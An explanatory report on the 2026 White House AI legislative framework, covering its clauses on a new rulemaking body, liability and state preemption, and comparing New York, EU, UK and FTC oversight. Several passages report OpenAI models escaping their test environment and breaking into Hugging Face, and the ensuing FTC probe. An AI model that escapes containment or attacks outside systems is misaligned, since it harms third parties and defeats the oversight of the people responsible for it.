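# The 2026 White House AI Framework: No New Regulator and Limited Liability for Developers

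## What did the White House recommend in March 2026?

The National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence is a list of legislative recommendations that the White House sent to Congress on 20 March 2026. The United States had no general federal law on AI at the time, but state legislators had introduced more than 700 AI-related bills in 2025, and at least 18 states had enacted substantive AI laws, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). The administration wanted a single national standard instead, and the framework outlines what that standard should include and exclude. The White House advised Congress against creating a new federal body to make rules for AI, and against what it called "open-ended liability". It also wanted to stop states from penalizing developers, the companies that build and train AI models, when someone else uses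 a model to break the law.

None of this is law. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that the document contains no directives even for the executive branch. Its release did not change state laws, agency powers or company duties. *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Jenner & Block, called it a "legislative wish list". It is also separate from the unpublished White House plan for overseeing the most powerful models, which is also known as a framework and which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described in September.

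### Origins in the fight over state laws

The framework followed two failed attempts in 2025 to get Congress to bar states from regulating AI. Republicans first put a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules into that summer's budget bill. The Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Marsha Blackburn to remove it (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). In December the White House tried to get similar language into the annual defense policy bill, but House Republican leaders left it out. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) called this the administration's second major defeat of the year on the subject.

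Between the two defeats, the administration published its AI Action Plan, a strategy aimed mostly at federal agencies. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), advised against sending AI-related federal money to states with burdensome AI rules, but left states free to pass "prudent laws". It also called for a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, had opened under President Biden, to ensure that they did not "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". The administration's concern about liability therefore went back at least to July 2025, when its target was a federal regulator.

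On 11 December 2025, within days of the defense bill failure, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Trump told the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Secretary to publish a list of "onerous" ones within 90 days. States on that list would risk losing some federal broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, and the FTC was to explain how its ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to them.

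Section 8 of the order commissioned the framework by asking two White House advisers to recommend legislation that would replace conflicting state AI laws with a uniform federal policy. It told them not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state AI laws on child safety, most data center infrastructure, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. The order does not address a new regulator or who should pay for harm, so the framework's advice on those points was added during drafting.

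The two advisers were David Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as special adviser for AI and crypto, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. According to the Washington Examiner's *White House unveils new framework to guide Congress on AI policy* (2026), Sacks also credited Ethan Klein, the chief technology officer; Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council; and Sriram Krishnan, the senior AI adviser. Sacks's term as special adviser ended a few days after the framework's publication.

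### The seven parts

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is four pages long, including the title page. It has 27 main recommendations, plus six sub-points in the last part. Most are a single sentence.

- **Part I, children:** parental controls, age checks such as a parent's attestation, and features to reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm on services that minors are likely to use.
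- **Part II, communities:** protection of household electricity bills from data center costs, faster federal permits, action against AI-enabled scams, and enough expertise in national security agencies to understand frontier models, the most capable models of the day.
- **Part III, intellectual property:** no action by Congress on whether training on copyrighted works is lawful, which the White House would leave to the courts, and possible new protection against AI replicas of a person's voice or likeness.
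- **Part IV, speech:** a bar on federal coercion of AI providers over content for partisan or ideological reasons, with a way for citizens to seek redress.
- **Part V, innovation:** "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out products under relaxed rules; easier access to federal data; and no new rulemaking body.
- **Part VI, workforce:** AI training within existing education programs, and more study of how AI changes the tasks in people's jobs.
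- **Part VII, state laws:** federal law to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", with lists of what states would keep and lose.

The official announcement, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), lists only six objectives. The case for overriding state laws appears in its closing paragraphs, outside the numbered list. The advice on a regulator and on liability appears only in the framework document itself.

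### The clause on a new rulemaking body

The last recommendation in part V is that Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". The White House wants Congress to support AI applications sector by sector, through "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise" and "industry-led standards".

Rulemaking is the process by which an agency uses power granted by Congress to issue rules with the force of law. For example, Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, and the FTC writes the detailed rules under it, including one finalized in 2025 that limits the use of children's data for AI training and targeted advertising (Kraus, 2026, *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*). Enforcement is taking action against those who break the rules. The FTC would be enforcing its 2025 rule if it took a games company to court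 for collecting data from ten-year-olds in breach of it. An official can have one power without the other, as a local prosecutor does in enforcing fraud statutes but not writing them.

The word "rulemaking" narrows the recommendation. On a plain reading, Congress could still set up an office that tests models or publishes voluntary standards, because neither job involves binding rules. Law firms' summaries tend to leave the word out. Cooper and colleagues describe a recommendation against any new federal agency dedicated to AI, and McGuireWoods describes one against any new federal regulatory body for it. The White House also asks Congress to "support" AI applications through existing regulators. Kraus infers from that word that the White House wants little regulation from them beyond what costs industry almost nothing.

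### The clause on open-ended liability

This clause is the sixth of seven recommendations in part I, which is about children. The White House writes that Congress should avoid "ambiguous standards about permissible content, or open-ended liability" that would likely cause "excessive litigation". Just before this, it asks Congress to place new requirements on AI services that minors use, and the clause is a caution about how to write those requirements. It does not mention states or developers.

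Liability is legal responsibility for a harm, usually by having to pay for it. Many injury lawsuits in the United States rest on negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. If a supermarket leaves spilled oil on the floor for an hour and a customer slips and breaks a wrist, the customer has to show three things to win a lawsuit: that the store owed its customers care, that it failed to take that care, and that this failure caused the injury.

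The first of those elements is the duty of care. A driver owes one to people on a crosswalk, but in most states a passer-by has no duty to rescue a drowning stranger. Judges developed most of these duties case by case, but a legislature can also write one into a statute, as Colorado did in its AI Act. The version that Kraus described in April 2026 required developers of systems that make consequential decisions to protect consumers from the risk of discrimination in the systems' intended uses. It had not yet taken effect and looked likely to change.

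Product liability covers harm from defective goods, and in many states the injured buyer can win without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A single space heater that leaves the factory with a loose wire has a manufacturing defect, while a whole line designed without a switch to cut the power when a heater tips over has a design defect. Several lawsuits allege that chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides, and a family in that position can try to argue that the chatbot worked as designed but the design lacked a safeguard it should have had.

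The White House does not define "open-ended", but these concepts suggest its concern. If a statute lists required features, a company knows in advance what to build, but if it requires only reasonable care to prevent harm to minors, a jury decides after the injury what the company should have done. Roll Call's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the clause seems to contradict a draft bill from Senator Blackburn, which would put a duty of care on AI developers. Kraus finds some irony in the wording, since the warning against ambiguity is itself "fairly ambiguous and open-ended" and could count against many different child-safety proposals.

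### The clause on third-party misuse

In the document's final line, in part VII, the White House asks Congress not to let states "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". Under this recommendation, a state could still prosecute a fraudster who used a chatbot to write fake letters from a bank, but it could not fine the chatbot's developer for that crime. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, take "third party" to include consumers and deployers (businesses that use a model in their own products).

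Although the sentence is about states, it is still advice to Congress, because states would lose this power only if Congress passed a law taking it away. Federal law displacing state law on the same subject is called preemption. Part VII would also forbid states to "regulate AI development". California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large AI companies to publish and follow a plan for managing the risks of their most advanced models. Kraus thinks the ban, if Congress enacted it, would be more likely to preempt this requirement than the bill's separate duty to report safety incidents, which concerns models already in use. The third-party clause would bind the states but leave Congress free to make developers liable under federal law.

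Part VII also says states would keep zoning power over data centers, control of their own use of AI, and the power to enforce "laws of general applicability", including laws on fraud, consumer protection and children. These laws bind everyone and do not single out AI. For example, a fraud statute covers a swindler who impersonates someone, whether or not the swindler uses AI to clone the person's voice.

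It is uncertain how much state law this exception preserves. The law firm Cooley regards it as significant, observing in *White House Releases AI Regulatory Blueprint* that most states and their attorneys general already use ordinary consumer protection law against AI developers, and that the framework leaves such law alone. Kraus is more doubtful. If "general applicability" has its technical meaning, states keep only laws that reach AI incidentally, and a child-safety statute written for chatbots could be preempted. That would be hard to reconcile with the December order, which directed the drafters to leave state AI laws on child safety alone. The phrase "including particular laws to protect children" can be read either way, so Congress would have to make clear in a bill which meaning it intended.

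The verb "penalize" is also open to interpretation. A civil penalty is money a wrongdoer pays to the government as a punishment and a deterrent, while damages compensate the injured person for a loss. When a factory poisons a river, the state may collect a penalty for every day of the discharge, while a fish farmer downstream sues for the value of the dead fish. A strict reading of a ban on penalizing developers would block fines like the state's but allow lawsuits like the farmer's. Crossan and colleagues read the clause more broadly, as a restriction on liability, and Cooper and colleagues see it as a "significant potential liability shield". Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, places it in a grey area because a plaintiff may describe the same injury as a user's crime or as the result of the developer's own bad design.

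### What summaries add

Some news coverage simplified the framework. Roll Call's opening sentence describes the White House as pushing against "open-ended liability" for AI firms, and the article explains only later that the phrase comes from the section on children. SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026) presents the same clause as a call for Congress to limit tech firms' liability for AI-related risks in general. Digital Health Insights combines it with the third-party clause in one sentence, as though the two formed a single position on liability. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) goes furthest, stating that the framework "would shield developers from lawsuits".

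The White House does not ask Congress for a general federal limit on liability for AI harm. It asks for restraint in drafting child-safety law and for a limit on states' power to act against developers over other people's crimes. Nothing in the document addresses a lawsuit by an adult injured by a company's own product, unless a third party's unlawful act was involved. Both clauses favor limiting developers' liability, however, so people who treat them as a single request may be right about what the administration would like.

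The framework names no agency, not even the FTC, although the Action Plan and the December order both did. It refers only to "existing regulatory bodies", and commentators often add specific agencies. Digital Health Insights reports that the Food and Drug Administration, the FTC and the Department of Health and Human Services would take on more AI oversight, and Crossan and colleagues give a similar list for health care. These are sensible guesses about which bodies the White House meant.

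### What the framework leaves out

The recommendations lack much of the detail needed to write a statute. According to McGuireWoods, they do not specify penalties, compliance mechanisms, oversight structures or how existing agencies should coordinate enforcement. The White House does not propose new powers or money for those agencies. It calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and safety features for minors, but does not say what the standard would require or which features it wants. It also does not explain how to resolve conflicts between its own recommendations, such as when a state uses an ordinary consumer protection law against a developer over something a user did.

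Kraus also found nothing in the framework on adults' privacy, the federal government's own use of AI in surveillance or weapons, or export controls for chips. Threats from AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons come under one recommendation in part II, about the technical capacity of national security agencies.

The framework has two clauses on liability, but its largest omission may be harm that no human intended. Cooper and colleagues note that the White House attends to people who misuse AI but pays little attention to AI that acts against or without human authority. The third-party clause assumes that a person or company broke the law. If an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, empties a customer's bank account through its own error, there may be no such third party, and the framework does not address who should bear the loss. California had already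 addressed part of that question in a 2025 law that prevents defendants in civil cases from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The White House also did not say whether the federal government should take over the responsibilities that states would lose. Given the administration's stated preference for a light touch, CSET's researchers suspect it would rather see Congress forbid states to regulate AI development, or to hold developers liable for others' misuse, and then decline to do either itself.

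## Why did the White House oppose a new AI regulator?

The framework recommends against creating a new rulemaking body but gives no reasons, beyond placing the recommendation in a part about "removing barriers to innovation". Officials, above all Kratsios and Sacks, gave reasons before and after the release. The strength of those reasons depends on what the White House was rejecting, and "rulemaking body" has a narrower meaning than most people give to "regulator".

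### What counts as a rulemaking body

New York and California show how much the power to make rules matters. Their laws place similar duties on frontier developers. One large difference, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), is that New York's RAISE Act lets a new state office adopt rules to carry out the law "as needed", while California's law gives its agency no broad power of that kind. New York officials could therefore require developers to publish more after an accident, while California officials would probably have to ask the legislature.

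The White House's phrase would cover a new independent agency that could write rules, meaning one outside the cabinet departments, like the Securities and Exchange Commission. It would also cover a new office inside a department with the same power, because the White House wrote "body" and not "agency". New York's office is set up this way, within a department that mainly oversees banks and insurers.

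Congress could get nearly the same result as creating a new AI regulator by giving rulemaking power to an existing official. Federal car safety law, for example, lets the Secretary of Transportation set standards, and the Secretary delegates that work to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. A statute that let the Commerce Secretary write AI rules, with a new staff to draft them, would arguably create no new rulemaking body.

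Giving an existing agency new powers is consistent with the first half of the recommendation, where the White House objects only to new bodies. It fits less well with the second half, where the White House wants existing regulators to support "sector-specific AI applications". An FTC rule for AI tutoring apps would therefore be closer to its advice than an FTC rule on how to train frontier models.

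The phrase doesn't cover a body that only tests models or publishes voluntary standards. The federal government already has such a body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a draft bill that would write CAISI into law as an evaluator and writer of voluntary standards. The bill would not make developers wait for government approval.

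A licensing agency that only approved or rejected individual products might fall outside the framework's wording, because its decisions would be orders, which lawyers distinguish from rules. But on the day of the release Kratsios said that the administration was deliberately not building a body with power to approve or ban models, according to TBPN Digest's *White House AI czar Michael Kratsios unveils first comprehensive national AI legislative* (2026). National security agencies would instead learn to evaluate models for their own purposes, without deciding what companies could sell.

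### The licensing proposals of 2023

The best-known call for such a body came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability. The agency would have the power to revoke the license of a developer that broke its safety standards. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. The White House recommended a similar approach three years later.

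That September, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published an outline for a law. They wanted an independent oversight body to license and audit companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The body's staff would work under conflict-of-interest rules. Congress did not enact the plan.

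In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that kept much of the idea but relied on a different institution. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a mandatory testing program in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying the most advanced models unless they take part.

Altman moved further, telling the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published on 2 June 2026, falls between his two positions. The blueprint, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision, would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Eight days later OpenAI's rival Anthropic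 proposed a testing regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of any model that failed. Both companies were by then asking for more federal oversight than the White House had recommended in March.

### Sector expertise and general-purpose models

The administration mainly argues that existing regulators know their fields. At a House hearing in January 2026, Kratsios said that the FDA should continue to regulate AI-powered medical diagnostics and the FAA should continue to regulate drones, according to IAPP's *How OSTP's Kratsios views future of US AI legislation, NIST's role*. A diagnostic tool can miss tumors or lead to needless biopsies. FDA reviewers already weigh those risks in other devices, and a general AI agency would have to learn how. An opinion article, Washington Examiner's *Trump AI framework puts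 ball in Congress's court*, makes a related case for regulating uses of AI and relying on NIST for the testing methods that agencies and companies need.

A separate agency could also duplicate rules. The maker of that diagnostic tool might have to pass different FDA and AI regulator tests for the same software. Congress could limit the overlap by confining the new agency to general-purpose models and leaving finished products to the FDA. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) addresses a similar overlap between state and federal law. It lets the state office designate a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as its own. A developer can then follow the federal standard and send New York a copy of each report.

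Kratsios's examples do not include a general-purpose model. Such a model can tutor a child, write software and answer questions about viruses, and no sector regulator is responsible for the model as a whole. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026) accepts that sector regulators may cope reasonably well with familiar applications. Its objection is about AI help with bioweapons, autonomous cyberattacks and model behavior that developers cannot control. For those risks, the White House would rely only on industry-led standards, which companies can abandon at any time.

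Events since March have strengthened this objection. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It is hard to say which sector regulator should have been monitoring those tests. The FDA and the FAA have no reason to inspect a software company's internal tests, and prosecutors and courts usually get involved only after the damage is done. Sector expertise is a good reason to leave medical AI with the FDA, but it doesn't settle who should oversee the underlying model.

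### Scarce staff and the missing check before release

Supporters of a central body also argue that the government has too few AI specialists to spread across dozens of agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth the work requires. It proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a national AI laboratory to bring that expertise together.

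CAISI's budget supports the point about scale. It has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, while its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. But pooling specialists does not require rulemaking power, so Congress could build the laboratory or enlarge CAISI without going against the White House's advice.

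Deciding whether a model is ready for release is different, because testers need some authority for their findings to change anything. CAISI tests frontier models under voluntary agreements, and Transformer reports that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it. If CAISI found that a model gives dangerous help with pathogens, the developer might well delay the release, but no federal AI statute would require it to.

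In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) propose filling this gap with licenses. Independent auditors would check each frontier model against standards set by a neutral technical agency such as NIST, and a government entity designated by Congress would issue the license. That entity could be an existing one, so even a licensing system would not require a new rulemaking body. Licensing would still give the government the approval power that Kratsios rejected.

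### Capture, costs and speed

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. The risk is serious in AI because the largest developers often understand their models better than any official does. Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from "the most technically capable party before it". OpenAI's blueprint would increase that risk because CAISI would develop its evaluation methods with the companies it evaluates.

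The risk of capture is a weaker argument for the White House's alternative than it appears, because companies lead the writing of industry-led standards and so have influence without capturing a regulator. A federal rulemaking body usually has to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and give reasons for its decision. Khan regards that open consultation as a protection against capture. Business leaders can also influence government decisions when there is no agency. Transformer describes the administration's decision this year to restrict exports of two Anthropic models as the result of a "war of influence" among people close to the president, including several business leaders, in which CAISI played only a marginal role.

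Cost is a related worry, because a large company can spread the price of lawyers and audits over far more revenue than a startup can. Kratsios made this argument against state laws at the January hearing, saying that a patchwork favors "deep-pocketed" technology companies, according to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*. The argument also applies to a federal license. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth for startups entering the frontier tier, and adds that the effect depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays.

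New York's law sets a high threshold, covering only developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A startup that builds an app on someone else's model has no duties under the law. The large developers also pay the office's running costs. These limits protect most small companies, but a threshold based on computing power may miss a dangerous model trained with less. Beier and MacCarthy criticize such thresholds as arbitrary for that reason.

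Sacks has made the argument about speed most bluntly. In June 2026, after leaving his post as special adviser, he said that an "FDA for AI" could make the United States lose its AI race with China. He put Chinese developers only six to nine months behind. On that estimate, a six-month review of each new model would use up most or all of the lead. Speaking the month before the Hugging Face break-in came to light, he also said he saw "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe but was open to being shown a problem, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

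In Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the framework a "try-first" approach. Companies would release products, and the government would write rules once problems appeared. There is good evidence that writing rules first can be slow. Khan cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

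Slow rulemaking does not make approval slow, however. Beier and MacCarthy would treat an audit as approved if the government did not act within a set time, as happens with large mergers. Khan points out that with the deadline in OpenAI's similar plan, an understaffed evaluator would let models through unexamined. Congress is usually slower than an agency, so if technical requirements need revising every few months, that is a reason to keep them out of statutes, but it does not settle whether officials or companies should write them.

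The White House makes the stronger case on AI products that an existing agency already understands. Its case is much weaker for frontier models. Most of the practical objections to a new regulator concern how Congress would design it. A high threshold, a deadline and enough staff would address many of them, though the staff would be the hardest to get.

### New York's office

New York, the European Union and the United Kingdom have each chosen a different arrangement. New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will oversee frontier developers under the RAISE Act from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week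 later the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The requirement resembles a license, but the law doesn't let DIGIT refuse a filing because a model is dangerous.

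DIGIT's other powers mostly concern information. Developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 72 hours, and large developers must also send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Large developers must publish a safety plan and follow it. If one breaks its plan, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. DIGIT can add reporting duties by rule and charge $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement, but it cannot order a developer to withdraw a model.

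Reason's article contrasts this office, DIGIT, with the White House's clause against a new AI regulator. The clause concerns only federal bodies, so it would not affect DIGIT. The larger threat to DIGIT is the separate recommendation that Congress stop states from regulating AI development.

### The European Union's AI Office

The EU comes closest to having the kind of regulator that the White House opposes. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is higher.

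The Commission can also demand technical documents and order a company to correct a problem. It does not license models, so a developer can release one without waiting for approval. But if the Commission finds that a model on sale poses a serious risk, it can order the company to reduce the risk or take the model off the market. On 11 September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's rogue agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents.

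The office has started with milder measures. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the incidents at AI labs as the first real test of the new powers.

The EU has strong powers but limited staff and little early warning of incidents. Its unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped to steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026). The article that quotes him, *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, from the Chinese outlet Yicai, also explains that national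 authorities enforce most of the rules on high-risk uses of AI. The EU therefore has both a central regulator for models and other regulators for their uses, whereas the White House treats these as alternatives.

### The United Kingdom's sector regulators

Britain's approach is the closest to the White House's. In a March 2023 white paper, the government declined to create an AI regulator and asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, within their own fields. For example, the medicines regulator handles AI in medical devices, and the financial regulator handles it in banking.

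These bodies can give binding orders under existing laws. The data protection regulator can order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In October 2023 it threatened to make Snap stop offering its My AI chatbot in Britain until the company had properly assessed the privacy risks to users, including children. It closed the case the next year after Snap produced a better assessment. The regulator could act because the problem involved personal data. It could not have acted against a model that gave good instructions for making a pathogen without misusing anyone's data.

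AISI does examine frontier models for dangers of that kind, but like CAISI it has no direct regulatory powers. Still, Transformer reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for recent models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none that CAISI found. A well-funded testing body can evidently improve models without making rules, as long as developers give it access and choose to fix what it finds.

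## What can existing agencies do about AI, and where do their powers stop?

If Congress followed the White House's advice, federal oversight of AI would rest mostly on agencies' existing powers. CSET's *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* supports relying on them, at least in the near term, but accepts that some gaps may need new legislation. The FTC has the widest reach because its main statute covers most businesses across industries. Its current investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI is the best test so far of what an existing agency can do about frontier models.

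### Unfair and deceptive practices

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It does not mention any technology, so it applies to an AI developer just as it does to a mattress company.

A practice is deceptive if a company's claim, or its silence about something important, is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. In April 2025, the FTC accused Workado of advertising its AI-text detector as 98% accurate when tests had shown it to be 53% accurate. Cases like this are fairly easy to prove because investigators only have to compare the advertisement with the product.

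A practice can be unfair even if the company told no lies. A memo from the FTC (2025) on its own powers sets out the three-part test in the statute:

1. The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC applied this test to AI in a 2023 case against the drugstore chain Rite Aid. It alleged that the chain's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves, and that employees had followed, searched or publicly accused some of them. Shoppers could not avoid the injury because Rite Aid had not told them about the system. Catching real shoplifters was a benefit, but the FTC said the company had taken few steps to check the system's accuracy. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

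The third part of the test protects many useful but imperfect products. A coding assistant that occasionally deletes a file may save its users far more work than it destroys, so the FTC would struggle to call it unfair.

### From a demand for documents to an order

An FTC consumer protection case usually begins with a civil investigative demand. The law does not let the FTC's consumer protection bureau use subpoenas to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, though news reports tend to call these demands subpoenas. A civil investigative demand goes further than a subpoena because it can require a company to write reports and answer questions as well as hand over existing documents. The company can ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to enforce the demand.

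The FTC can issue a complaint when its commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. The company may settle by accepting an order without admitting liability, and the FTC then takes public comments for 30 days before deciding whether to make the order final. If the company contests the complaint, it goes to trial before an administrative law judge at the agency. It can appeal first to the commissioners, who approved the complaint, and then to a federal appeals court. An order normally becomes binding 60 days after the FTC serves it.

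The order requires the company to stop the practice, but it usually carries no fine for a first violation of Section 5. If the company later breaks the order, the FTC can seek a fine, which in 2025 was at most $53,088 for each violation. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken that order.

Congress has made some exceptions that let the FTC seek penalties for a first offense under certain other statutes, including the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, and against a company that knowingly breaks one of the FTC's rules on unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC can also seek penalties against a company that knew the agency had already condemned the same practice in a litigated case against someone else. It could therefore seek a fine at once from an AI company that unlawfully collected children's data, but probably not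 from one that misled adults about the safety of its models.

### Refunds after AMG Capital

Until 2021, the FTC could often get customers their money back even when it couldn't fine a company. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency go straight to federal court for an injunction, and for decades many courts also ordered refunds in these cases.

The Supreme Court ended that practice in AMG Capital Management v. FTC. A trial court had ordered Scott Tucker, who ran a payday lending business, to pay $1.27 billion, according to Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). The justices unanimously reversed the award. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that Section 13(b) mentions only injunctions and applies when someone "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, which suggests that Congress meant it to prevent harm, not compensate for it.

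The FTC can still seek refunds for a first violation, but only after completing its own administrative case and obtaining a final order, as the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains. It must then sue in federal court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". A developer that invented its safety test results might well meet that standard, but one that ran a dangerous test in a badly secured environment might not, even if it did more damage. A bill introduced in 2021 would have restored the old power, but Congress did not pass it.

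### Slow rulemaking

The FTC could avoid some of these limits by writing a rule, because knowing violations of a rule carry fines from the start. But before it proposes a rule on unfair or deceptive practices, it needs reason to believe the practice is "prevalent". The rule must define the practice specifically. Unlike most federal agencies, the FTC must also offer informal hearings, where interested parties have a limited right to cross-examine witnesses.

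The FTC's "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have made subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start, shows how long rulemaking can take. The agency began work on it in 2019 and finished in October 2024. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw it out because the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis of the rule's costs and benefits.

The prevalence requirement is particularly awkward for frontier AI. Only a handful of companies build these models, and a new danger may first appear at one of them. By the time a practice is clearly common, developers may have released several more generations of models.

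### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC normally keeps its investigations secret, but on 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was looking into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face (Walker, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, 2026). A senior FTC official told Reuters that the break-in had made the matter more urgent (BNN Bloomberg, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

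On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. It asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to reporters, including those at CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the agency (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

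The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company began pitching its planned share sale to investors. The FTC said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them. Anthropic had told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). By early December the FTC had not announced a complaint against either company.

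The legal basis is the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and the list of documents suggests that the FTC is considering both. Marketing materials and privacy policies would help show deception. If a company told customers that it tested models in secure conditions while its own records described repeated escapes, the FTC would have a fairly conventional case.

Unfairness would be harder to prove. Hugging Face could hardly have avoided an attack by another company's experimental models, but the FTC would also have to show substantial injury to consumers, perhaps to users whose data or projects the attack exposed. OpenAI could argue that testing models for hacking ability benefits the public by revealing dangers before release. The FTC's best reply would be that a properly sealed test would reveal the same dangers without the break-in.

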